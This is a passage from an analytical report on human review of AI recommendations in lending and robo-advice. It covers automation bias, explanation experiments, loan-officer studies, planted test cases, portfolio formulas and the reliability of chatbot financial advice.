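That reviewer also gets no feedback on the wrong refusals. People seem to rely on advice more sensibly when they can see results. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 online participants played a game of drilling for oil, most of them with software suggesting where to drill. They saw the yield after every attempt, and they relied on the software about as much as its accuracy justified. Solans and colleagues did not test the game without feedback, so something else about it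 may explain the result. Repeated practice does not guarantee sensible reliance. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### A review that adds errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers accept 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

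| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers overturn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The reviewers catch 30 errors but overturn 45 correct results. With the 70 errors they miss, that makes 115 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if the lender had followed the system every time.

Two rates describe what went wrong:

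over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

under-reliance = right recommendations overturned ÷ all right recommendations = 45 ÷ 900 = 5%.

Under-reliance means rejecting a system's advice when it is right. The 5% looks harmless next to the 70%, but it applies to nine times as many cases. Review reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − over-reliance) × wrong recommendations > under-reliance × right recommendations.

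These reviewers correct more errors than they introduce only when the system is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If the lender improved its model so that only 40 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the same reviewers would catch 12 errors and introduce 48, leaving 76 wrong decisions instead of 40.

Many firms track only how often reviewers agree with the system, which is 92.5% here. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that the same agreement rate can occur with very different levels of accuracy. In this example the reviewers overturned 75 recommendations, and the agreement rate would be 92.5% whether or not those recommendations were wrong. After review, there would be 25 errors if all 75 had been wrong and 175 if all had been right.

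The reviewers in the example have some skill. Of the 75 recommendations they overturned, 30 were wrong, whereas only seven or eight would have been wrong if they had chosen at random. They would still do more good by overturning fewer recommendations and choosing them better.

The number of errors also leaves out their cost. Suppose the 30 errors the reviewers caught were loans that would have gone bad, and the 45 they introduced were refusals of people who would have repaid. At the earlier rates of £3,000 lost on a bad loan and £400 earned on a good one, the reviewers save £90,000 and give up £18,000. The lender gains overall despite 15 extra wrong decisions, but 45 people are wrongly refused loans. A lender should therefore count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately.

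### Separating automation bias from ordinary mistakes

An over-reliance rate of 70% overstates how often the system misled reviewers, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of people predicting incomes and reoffending, included a group who never saw the AI's recommendations. It calculated how often this group happened to agree with the wrong recommendations and used the result as a baseline.

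A lender can do the same. If its reviewers, working without the system, would have been wrong in 50 of the 100 cases, the advice accounts for only about 20 of the 70 errors they accepted. Making reviewers less deferential could prevent those 20, but preventing the other 50 would take better information or training.

The lender also has to know which recommendations were wrong, and loan outcomes are a poor guide. Refused applicants have no loan outcome, and a single default does not prove that an approval was a mistake, because the lender expects some defaults at every score. Errors that the lender can verify from the file are better evidence, such as another person's missed payment recorded against the applicant or a misapplied rule.

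Human review is even harder to assess for fairness, because a model's maker and the firm using it may define fair treatment differently and so disagree about which recommendations a reviewer should have rejected. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to establish whether automation bias affected the result, and that for now only expert testimony could prove it.

### When explanations make people more deferential

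One might expect reviewers to catch more errors if they can see the system's reasoning. In experiments with laypeople, this has mostly not happened.

In their 2022 pilot, Jakubik and colleagues asked 121 online workers to decide on 12 real loan applications from Lending Club, where individuals lent to each other. The AI's recommendation was wrong for four of them. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw predicted outcomes (the expected profit or loss from lending and from not lending). A third saw how much weight the model generally gave each input.

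People followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 70.9% with predicted outcomes and 62.5% with the feature-based explanation. The increase with predicted outcomes was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). It came mostly from recommendations not to lend, so a predicted loss may have frightened people into agreeing. About 66% of decisions were correct in every group, because those who saw predicted outcomes also followed more of the right recommendations. The workers earned a bonus of four cents per correct decision, which gave them little reason to examine each case closely.

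In a larger study, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested explanations that people could explore for themselves. They recruited 306 people, most without a background in machine learning. Each assessed ten loan applications described by 11 facts, such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

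One group received only the advice. A second could open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, which for one of them highlighted the facts the person had relied on. The last group could question an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023.

| Help beyond the advice | Final answers that matched the AI | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy |
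|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chatbot using the person's own reasons | 85% | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 11% | 48% | 63% |

The two middle columns cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Explanations made people more willing to abandon their own view, whether or not it was right. When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, people who used the GPT-4 assistant kept their answer only 11% of the time. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

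The GPT-4 group also spent the most time, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for people without explanations, but they understood less well which facts influenced the model than people who used the dashboard or the scripted chatbots. He and colleagues suspect that fluent explanations gave people a false sense of understanding. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the individual figures are rough. A newer assistant might also do better or be even more persuasive.

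### When explanations help

Working loan evaluators have used explanations more successfully. Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about applicants and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The researchers worked with a microlending platform operating in China and judged the decisions by default rates (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Better together*, 2025).

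In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it. It did help them choose the right cases to disagree on, particularly those in which the reasons seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse. Overall, collaboration between the evaluators and the algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

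An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against other information. In an abstract for *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made much better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. For example, if a system lists "unstable employment" as its main reason but the applicant's payslips show six years with the same employer, a reviewer who has both can see the mistake at once, but could easily miss it with only one of them.

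### Experts doing their own work

The contrast between laypeople and loan evaluators fits a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine relied on crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the decisions. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Three studies found automation bias among such experts, but the evidence was much weaker.

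This is good reason to doubt that a figure like 11% applies to professional underwriters. But the studies also differed in their tasks and systems, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. An expert who rarely defers to a system may also still use it badly.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending to them, and earned more if that person had added well or repaid generously.

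Some professionals chose without help. Others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told them which AI had produced the grades, but they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice) rather than automation bias.

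The advice still influenced the professionals, who favoured women without AI and men with the generic AI. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, though a preference based on nationality remained. A bank could conclude that reviewers who often reject the system's advice think independently, even while the system's bias shifts their decisions as a group.

Professionals in other fields also depart from advice in ways that do not always help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which people frequently overrode the AI. In one study of sentencing, the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the recommendation. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average,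 but more information about the case did.

### What loan officers add

The most detailed recent evidence on lending comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans approved by 24 loan officers in 2024. For each application, an AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

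The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But on about 43% of the loans, the officers' changes reduced the profit. Officers added more value when their notes recorded facts that the model lacked, such as family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less during busy hours and around public holidays, when they were probably tired. They also added less when they had targets to meet and had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or when they came from the same hometown as the borrower.

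The average gain is less certain than these patterns. Officers typically lent more and charged less interest than the AI recommended. To estimate the AI's profit, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. If smaller loans are easier to repay, the officers' advantage is overstated. The company also kept no records of rejected applications, so the study cannot show how many good applicants the officers turned away.

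Human review can also cost borrowers money, so an applicant who asks for it may end up worse off. *Second Opinions* studies borrowers whom LendingClub picked at random for human verification. They ended up with higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments predicted who would default beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers had noticed real differences in risk. They may also have raised rates out of caution.

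### Deciding before seeing the advice

A lender can hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision and a reason. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people who formed their own view first used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by He and colleagues, reduced over-reliance by making people think harder before accepting advice.

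Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is far from a complete remedy. Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues decided first, and even those without explanations gave up 43% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it doesn't measure how much deciding first helped.

Reviewers who decide first also need enough information to do so. The reviewer whose screen showed only a score and the word "refuse" could not have formed an independent view. If the lender provides the full file and stores the initial decision, it can count how often reviewers were right at first and then changed their minds.

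### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Reviewers can do more good if they look at fewer, more doubtful cases. Suppose the system in the invented example flags the 200 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. With the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, the reviewers catch 18 errors and introduce 7. That leaves 89 wrong decisions, fewer than the 100 the system would make alone. The reviewers also have five times as long for each case.

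The calculation assumes that reviewers perform as well on doubtful cases as on others. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement essential in lending, particularly when a case is ambiguous. But Ziadeh and Knoche report that people often rely more on AI in these cases, because the data conflict.

Selective referral can also increase discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers loan decisions that a model flags as uncertain and refers to a human reviewer. The reviewer may approve an applicant whom the model underestimated because it had little data on similar people. But the reviewer may also turn a doubtful approval into a refusal, and may do so more often for members of a disadvantaged group. Those applicants would have been better off with the model alone. The paper argues that a lender should not expect the helpful overrides to favour under-represented groups.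 A lender that uses referral should therefore compare how many refusals and how many approvals reviewers reverse in each group.

The other 40 errors in the example never reach a reviewer, because the system made them with high confidence. If an applicant's file includes someone else's missed payment, the model may produce a wrong result with high confidence. Applicants therefore still need a way to request a review themselves.

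### Authority and time to overrule

Some reviewers see an error but lack the power to act on it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of giving people that power. Their experiment covered 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later and used an AI model to set credit limits. A randomly chosen half received a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

The suppliers with the slider departed further from the model, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. The reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts or social media presence, about which the model had little information. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk but won more orders. Discretion was therefore most useful where people had information that the model lacked, but some people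 used their discretion to pursue sales.

How a lender judges its reviewers affects how they use their authority. In July 2024 the Chinese company began evaluating officers on the quality of their loans rather than mainly on the number. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and that sales targets and personal ties did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage than before.

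A lender can reduce the fear of blame by judging overrides as a group. In the £5,000 loan example, reversed refusals make money overall as long as fewer than about 12% of the loans go bad. Nobody should have to answer for a single default within that limit. The lender can also require a short reason whether the reviewer agrees with the system or overrules it, so that agreeing is no longer easier. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on the results.

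Reviewers' time costs money, but it may pay for itself. The World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014) put the average loan officer's pay at roughly $11 per loan and the additional profit at just over $35. Credit models have improved a great deal since then, so a lender would need to repeat the calculation with its own figures.

### Planting test cases

A lender can check whether any of these changes worked by planting test cases with known answers among the real ones. For example, it might copy an old application, add a debt and a letter showing that the debt was settled, and record whether the reviewer notices. Some test cases should have correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every recommendation would get a perfect score.

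Testing reviewers on more cases gives a more precise estimate of their performance. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 21% and 39%. If they catch 6 of 20, the range is roughly 10% to 50%. Under-reliance takes more cases to measure. In the invented example, review stops adding errors once under-reliance falls to 3.3%, and the lender would need about 600 sound cases to distinguish that rate from 5%.

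The lender can use the same files to measure automation bias by showing the system's recommendation to only half the reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half misses. It can then tell reviewers how they did, giving them feedback they cannot get from refused applicants. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. It is unproven whether planted cases also make loan reviewers more careful.

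Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. The law may still require a lender in that position to offer applicants a human review, but the lender cannot count the review as a safeguard.

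## Giving investment advice that clients understand and can overrule

A robo-adviser's client, like a loan reviewer, can accept or reject a recommendation and may be tempted to accept it unchecked. But the right answer is harder to determine for a portfolio than for a loan. A reviewer can establish that a debt was settled, whereas whether a portfolio that is half shares suits a client depends on when they need the money and how much they can bear to lose. Clients over-rely on the advice when they accept a portfolio that conflicts with their own circumstances, such as a plan to buy a house in two years.

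### From answers to a portfolio

To decide how much each risk category should hold in shares, a robo-adviser can use a standard formula from portfolio theory:

proportion in shares = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance).

The expected excess return is how much more shares are expected to earn in a year than a safe account. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns spread around their average. Risk aversion measures how strongly the client dislikes uncertainty and is the only part of the formula that comes from the questionnaire.

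The formula rests on an assumption about what a portfolio is worth to the client. If w is the proportion in shares, that value is

w × expected excess return − ½ × risk aversion × w² × variance.

Doubling the proportion in shares doubles the expected gain but quadruples the deduction for risk. The formula gives the proportion beyond which adding more shares makes the client worse off.

Suppose the service expects an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, so the variance is 0.18², or 0.0324. For a client with a risk aversion of 3, the proportion in shares is 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324), or 51%. The table shows the results for a £10,000 account, with the rest in a safe account that keeps its value.

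| Risk aversion | Proportion in shares | Amount in shares | Loss if shares fall by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | £7,720 | £3,090 |
| 3 | 51% | £5,140 | £2,060 |
| 5 | 31% | £3,090 | £1,230 |
| 8 | 19% | £1,930 | £770 |

If two neighbouring categories stand for risk aversions of 3 and 5, the choice between them moves a fifth of the client's savings. When a client's questionnaire total is close to the boundary, one answer can decide the category.

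The steps are similar at a leading French robo-adviser, whose portfolios appear in Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi's *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (2026). Its nine risk profiles hold between 15% and 100% in shares, and each step up adds 5 to 20 percentage points.

The recommended portfolio also depends on the service's own forecasts. If the service lowers the expected excess return from 5% to 4%, the client with a risk aversion of 3 goes from 51% in shares to 41%, even if the client's answers stay the same. This is one reason why clients learn little from the name of their risk category. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, review audits of American and European robo-advisers from around 2018 to 2020. In these audits, some questions had no observable effect on the client's category, and services that gave a client the same risk label could recommend substantially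 different portfolios.

Under the formula's assumptions, putting a client one risk category out costs them fairly little. For a client with a risk aversion of 5, getting the portfolio for 3 is equivalent to paying an extra fee of 0.34% a year, or £34 on £10,000. But this assumes that the client stays invested through a crash. Someone who was prepared to lose £1,230 and loses £2,060 may sell everything at the bottom, which can cost far more.

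*Robo-advising* (2019) proposes relying less on the questionnaire and sometimes asking clients to choose a portfolio themselves as markets change. The service then updates its estimate of their risk aversion from what they pick. Each request takes the client's time, so the service has to decide when the extra information is worth that time.

### Explaining the recommendation in pounds

Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul went through EU rules, including MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, to identify the questions that an explanation of robo-advice has to answer. A firm might respond with a feature attribution, such as a chart showing that risk tolerance counted most and age least. That shows clients which of their own answers mattered, but not what they stood to gain or lose when they gave them.

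A more useful explanation would give the amounts for the recommended category and the one next to it:

"We would put £5,140 of your £10,000 into shares. If shares fell by 40%, you would lose about £2,060. You told us you would keep your investments if they dropped by a fifth. If you had said you would sell, we would have put £3,090 into shares, and the same fall would cost you about £1,230."

This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one a refused borrower might get. A client who misread the question about falling markets could catch the mistake before investing, and one who understood it can judge whether they could tolerate losing £2,060. The firm should add that shares could fall by more than 40%.

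### Explanations that made little difference

So far, experiments with other kinds of explanation have been discouraging. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, built a simplified robo-adviser for life insurance, which many French people use as a savings product. Compared with no explanation, explanations based on the client's characteristics did not improve people's understanding or help them distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. A version written as a dialogue made people trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment.

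Boulu-Reshef and colleagues tested an explanation in a randomised trial with clients of the French robo-adviser, covering 4,645 contracts. After the questionnaire, one group saw only their recommended risk profile, while the other also saw a bar chart of factors such as time horizon, attitude to risk and financial capacity. Both groups could open a panel to compare the other profiles and choose a different one.

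Clients accepted the recommended profile in 55.3% of contracts with the chart and 54.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chart also had no reliable effect on how far the other clients moved from the recommendation or how often they opened the panel. Acceptance differed more by device, with the odds about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer after allowing for age, income, financial knowledge and other differences. Clients were not assigned to devices at random, so the phone itself may not be the cause.

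The chart was weak because it showed the typical client with the same risk profile, not how the person's own answers had led to the recommendation, and it omitted potential losses. The trial is therefore good evidence against that kind of chart, but it did not test the explanation in pounds. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of success, for the same reason that a reviewer's agreement rate is. A good explanation might persuade some clients to accept a suitable profile and others to reject an unsuitable one, leaving the acceptance rate unchanged.

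In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI advice changes people's portfolios. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. Two OpenAI models had produced the recommendations from identical information, but one was aggressive and the other conservative.

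The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). After the advice, the two groups' averages were 0.37 apart. If one model recommended 80% in shares and the other 40%, for example, the groups' average share allocations would differ by roughly 15 percentage points because of which model they got.

Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. Adding a short rationale for the advice made no detectable difference. Which recommendation participants received affected how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. The AI therefore mostly influenced their level of risk, and only they could know what level was right for them.

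### A banker's name and a good year

The apparent source of advice can matter more than an explanation of it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The researchers trained a model to predict which personal loans would default, and 27 bankers then used its risk assessments to write their own recommendations. In two branches, 130 customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, first alone and again after receiving advice. At least one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions.

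For four of the ten loans, the AI's advice and the bankers' advice were identical. Customers followed it 79% of the time when told that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% when told that it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, the banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans.

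The advice was right about seven of the ten loans with or without the bankers. A third group, which wasn't told about the AI, followed the bankers' advice about as often as the group that knew. A later online experiment with 100 people pointed to emotional trust in the adviser as the main reason, and did not support the idea that people expected better advice from a banker and an AI together.

Following the advice paid off here, with final payoffs an estimated 45% higher in the group told about both the banker and the AI than in the AI-only group. That estimate rests on ten loans and on advice that was mostly right. If the advice had been mostly wrong, the same reassurance would have cost customers money, as Yang and colleagues warn. A firm that puts an adviser's name on automated advice should therefore say what the adviser did, for example "Anna checked that this portfolio fits your plan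 to retire in 2031." Anna can be asked about that claim, whereas a photograph of her next to the recommendation gains customers' trust even if she checked nothing.

A mathematical guarantee, by contrast, impressed people very little. Formal verification proves that software has a property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. For a robo-adviser, the property might be that no combination of answers gives a risk-averse client a high-risk portfolio.

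Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in an online experiment to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to hand over to an adviser. The adviser was a robo-adviser with no quality assurance, one certified by a well-known testing agency, one with a mathematical proof of correctness, or a certified human.

| Adviser | Median amount invested | Average amount invested | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt they understood the adviser (1 to 5) |
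|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no assurance | €50,000 | €51,673 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | €50,000 | €54,454 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Robo-adviser, verified | €65,000 | €56,020 | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | €62,500 | €59,696 | 3.27 | 3.25 |

The three robo-advisers did not differ significantly in trust or the amount invested, although the difference in medians looks large. They did differ in how well people felt they understood them. The description of the proof included almost nothing about how the software chose investments, so people may have felt they understood it without understanding much about it.

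Participants then learned whether their investment had gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years, and this changed their trust far more than any certificate had. Five years of returns mostly reflect the market, so clients who judge an adviser by them will trust a bad one in a boom and leave a good one after a crash. A firm still has good reason to want the proof, because it rules out a class of errors that no client could detect. But the proof cannot show that the questionnaire correctly classified someone as risk-averse.

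Explanations may also lead clients to stick with a model after its advice fails. In a 2021 experiment, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, people who had received detailed explanations were less likely to abandon a model after it failed. Sticking with it is sensible if the failure was bad luck, but harmful if the model is broken.

### Starting from the client's own plan

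Software can comment on a portfolio that the client has proposed instead of recommending one. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 21 people, most of whom had invested in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. The participants built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor aged 40 and revised it twice, with a different assistant each time.

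The two assistants used the same OpenAI model. One recommended funds to buy or sell at the click of a button. The other asked people to write down what they planned to do and why, then added comments to their text, for example that two of their funds overlapped.

| | Recommended funds | Commented on the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident in their decision | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
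| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Average number of countries added | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 | 10 |

The fall from 18 to 9 would require half of those who felt confident with the recommendations to have been disappointed. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the recommendations, or felt that the decisions were less their own. One participant admitted giving the assistant "more freedom than I usually would have". Another said the comments gave "a bit more control and agency".

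The comments had drawbacks too. Some people found them too general to act on, and one noticed that he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy. People who had already settled on a plan tended to dismiss criticism of it. The study had few participants, most of them recruited through the researchers' contacts, and used invented fund prices, so its figures can only suggest what to test next. The even split in preferences is a reason to offer both. A service could ask new clients to write one sentence about what the money is for and the most they could stand to lose, then show its recommendation and mark any conflict with what they wrote.

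### Whether robo-advisers make clients passive

Critics argue that robo-advisers encourage passivity as well as serving people who already want to leave their savings alone. Gamba and colleagues quote the sociologist Adam Hayes, who describes the services as "actively constructing passive investors" through automation, interface design and defaults. They also cite evidence on one platform where a slider started everyone at 50% in shares. Investors who had previously held only shares stayed at 50%, which halved their allocation to shares, and first-time users were the least likely to change the setting.

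Automatic rebalancing can surprise clients after they have signed up. Suppose a client has £10,000 in a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and shares fall by 30%. The account is now worth £8,200, and the service sells £720 of bonds to buy more of the shares that have just fallen, to restore the 60/40 split. The client agreed to this, but someone who first learns of it in the middle of a crash may feel that the software is gambling with what is left.

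The argument for robo-advice is that clients choose to delegate, and that this is often a good choice. Most people do not want to compare funds every month, and those who try often hold too few investments. Rossi and Utkus (2024), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, with larger gains for people whose portfolios had been less diversified.

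Human advice costs more and may be no more personal. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households whose advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust automatically as the investor ages. If investments earn 5% a year before costs, £10,000 grows over 20 years to about £16,400 at the higher cost and £21,900 at the lower one. The advisers' preferences also explained more of the differences between portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or time horizon.

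It is less clear whether robo-advice also saves clients from costly trades. Rules can stop people from buying in excitement and selling in fear, but Bianchi and Brière (2026), also cited by Choi and colleagues, found that robo-advice in employee savings plans increased both attention and trading. This finding weakens both the argument that robo-advice reduces trading costs and the claim that it makes people passive.

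The French robo-adviser's clients also made active choices when they signed up. They overruled the recommendation in 45% of contracts, and in nearly four out of five of those cases they chose more risk. Many who were advised to hold 70% in shares went straight to 100%, which Boulu-Reshef and colleagues take as a sign that these clients had made up their minds before answering the questionnaire. Clients who overrule the service exercise agency, but their choice may still be unwise. The trial followed clients only until they signed, so it cannot show whether they stayed involved afterwards.

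Evidence on outcomes favours delegation, particularly for people who would otherwise hold a few risky investments or pay high fees. Being passive does not in itself harm clients who delegated knowingly and can still leave. The stronger objection is that the defaults may serve the firm's interests rather than the client's. Feng and colleagues note that robo-advisers often favour funds issued by their own parent company. Gamba and colleagues add that some place clients' uninvested cash in accounts that pay less than the market rate, a decision clients cannot freely delegate if they don't know about it. If a service keeps a tenth of a £10,000 account in cash at two percentage points below the market rate, the client loses £20 a year and will probably never notice. From 100,000 such clients, the firm or its affiliates could gain up to £2 million a year.

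People may not be wary enough of giving software this kind of power. In *First impressions of a financial AI assistant*, Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara (2023) showed 127 people a video of an invented banking assistant that either acted on its own initiative or waited for instructions. The difference did not affect their trust in the assistant or their intention to use it. But the participants had no money at stake. Many respondents to the Consumer Reports survey also objected when asked directly about agents acting without approval.

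### Asking a chatbot about money

Many people now ask a general chatbot instead of a robo-adviser. ADA News' *Why AI advice may be unreliable in personal finance*, citing CNBC, reports a survey in which nearly two-thirds of adults, and more than 80% of millennials and Generation Z, used chatbots as a source of financial advice. Raconteur reports a Lloyds Bank estimate that more than 28 million UK adults, about half the adult population, had used AI tools for financial guidance within a year.

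These figures may be too high. In a 2025 Pew survey, only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT for any purpose. Use has grown since, and there are other chatbots. But surveys can inflate the total by counting people who ask what a bond is together with people who ask which bond to buy.

Few good measurements exist of how often chatbots are wrong, and they go out of date quickly. Mind Matters (2025) put 12 financial questions to four chatbots in March 2025, giving half a mark for sound reasoning with faulty arithmetic. ChatGPT-4o scored highest, with 5 out of 12, and Gemini 2 lowest, with 1.5, according to VICE. MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that in September 2025 the consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, consumer rights and other matters, and found "inaccurate, unclear and risky advice".

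Other tests combine several qualities into one score, so the scores are not error rates. Which? also tested five free tools and marked each answer out of 100, weighting accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility equally. Raconteur reports that ChatGPT scored 82 out of 100 in a test of this kind by the comparison site PsyFi Money. Companies have since replaced the models tested in 2025 with much stronger ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots make mistakes.

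Advice can also be inconsistent. OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Georgia and a university in Rome asked seven chatbots hypothetical financial questions. The advice varied with the chatbot and with the gender and race of the person described. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* notes that the advice was not necessarily incorrect. Several portfolios can be reasonable for the same person, but race is not a valid reason to choose between them.

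The most quoted figure on losses is also the least reliable. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. If only about a third of adults had used ChatGPT, roughly half of all chatbot users would have lost money this way, which is hard to believe. People may also blame the advice for losses caused by a fall in the market. On the other hand, the survey could count only the losses that people noticed.

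That last point comes from the finance professor Pawan Jain, who discusses both surveys in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*. Jain imagines a retired 63-year-old woman who asks a chatbot when to start drawing her state pension. The chatbot answers clearly and confidently but doesn't account for her husband's poor health, which could reverse the recommendation. The answer satisfies her, so she never calls a financial planner, and she may not discover the omission for years.

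A better model might make fewer calculation errors and still give her the wrong answer, because she did not mention her husband and it did not prompt her to. She could reduce the risk by asking, "Which facts about me would change this advice?" Jain suggests consulting a professional when the sum is large, the decision affects taxes or cannot be reversed, or the answer depends on personal details. Jain considers chatbots excellent for learning what a term means or preparing questions for an adviser.

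### What a regulated adviser owes the client

The retired woman would also have had more legal protection with a regulated adviser, whether human or automated. Under MiFID II, a firm that recommends an investment to a particular person must first find out about their knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and attitude to risk. It must also give ordinary clients a written statement of how the advice suits them. The UK has kept similar rules. In the United States, an investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first.

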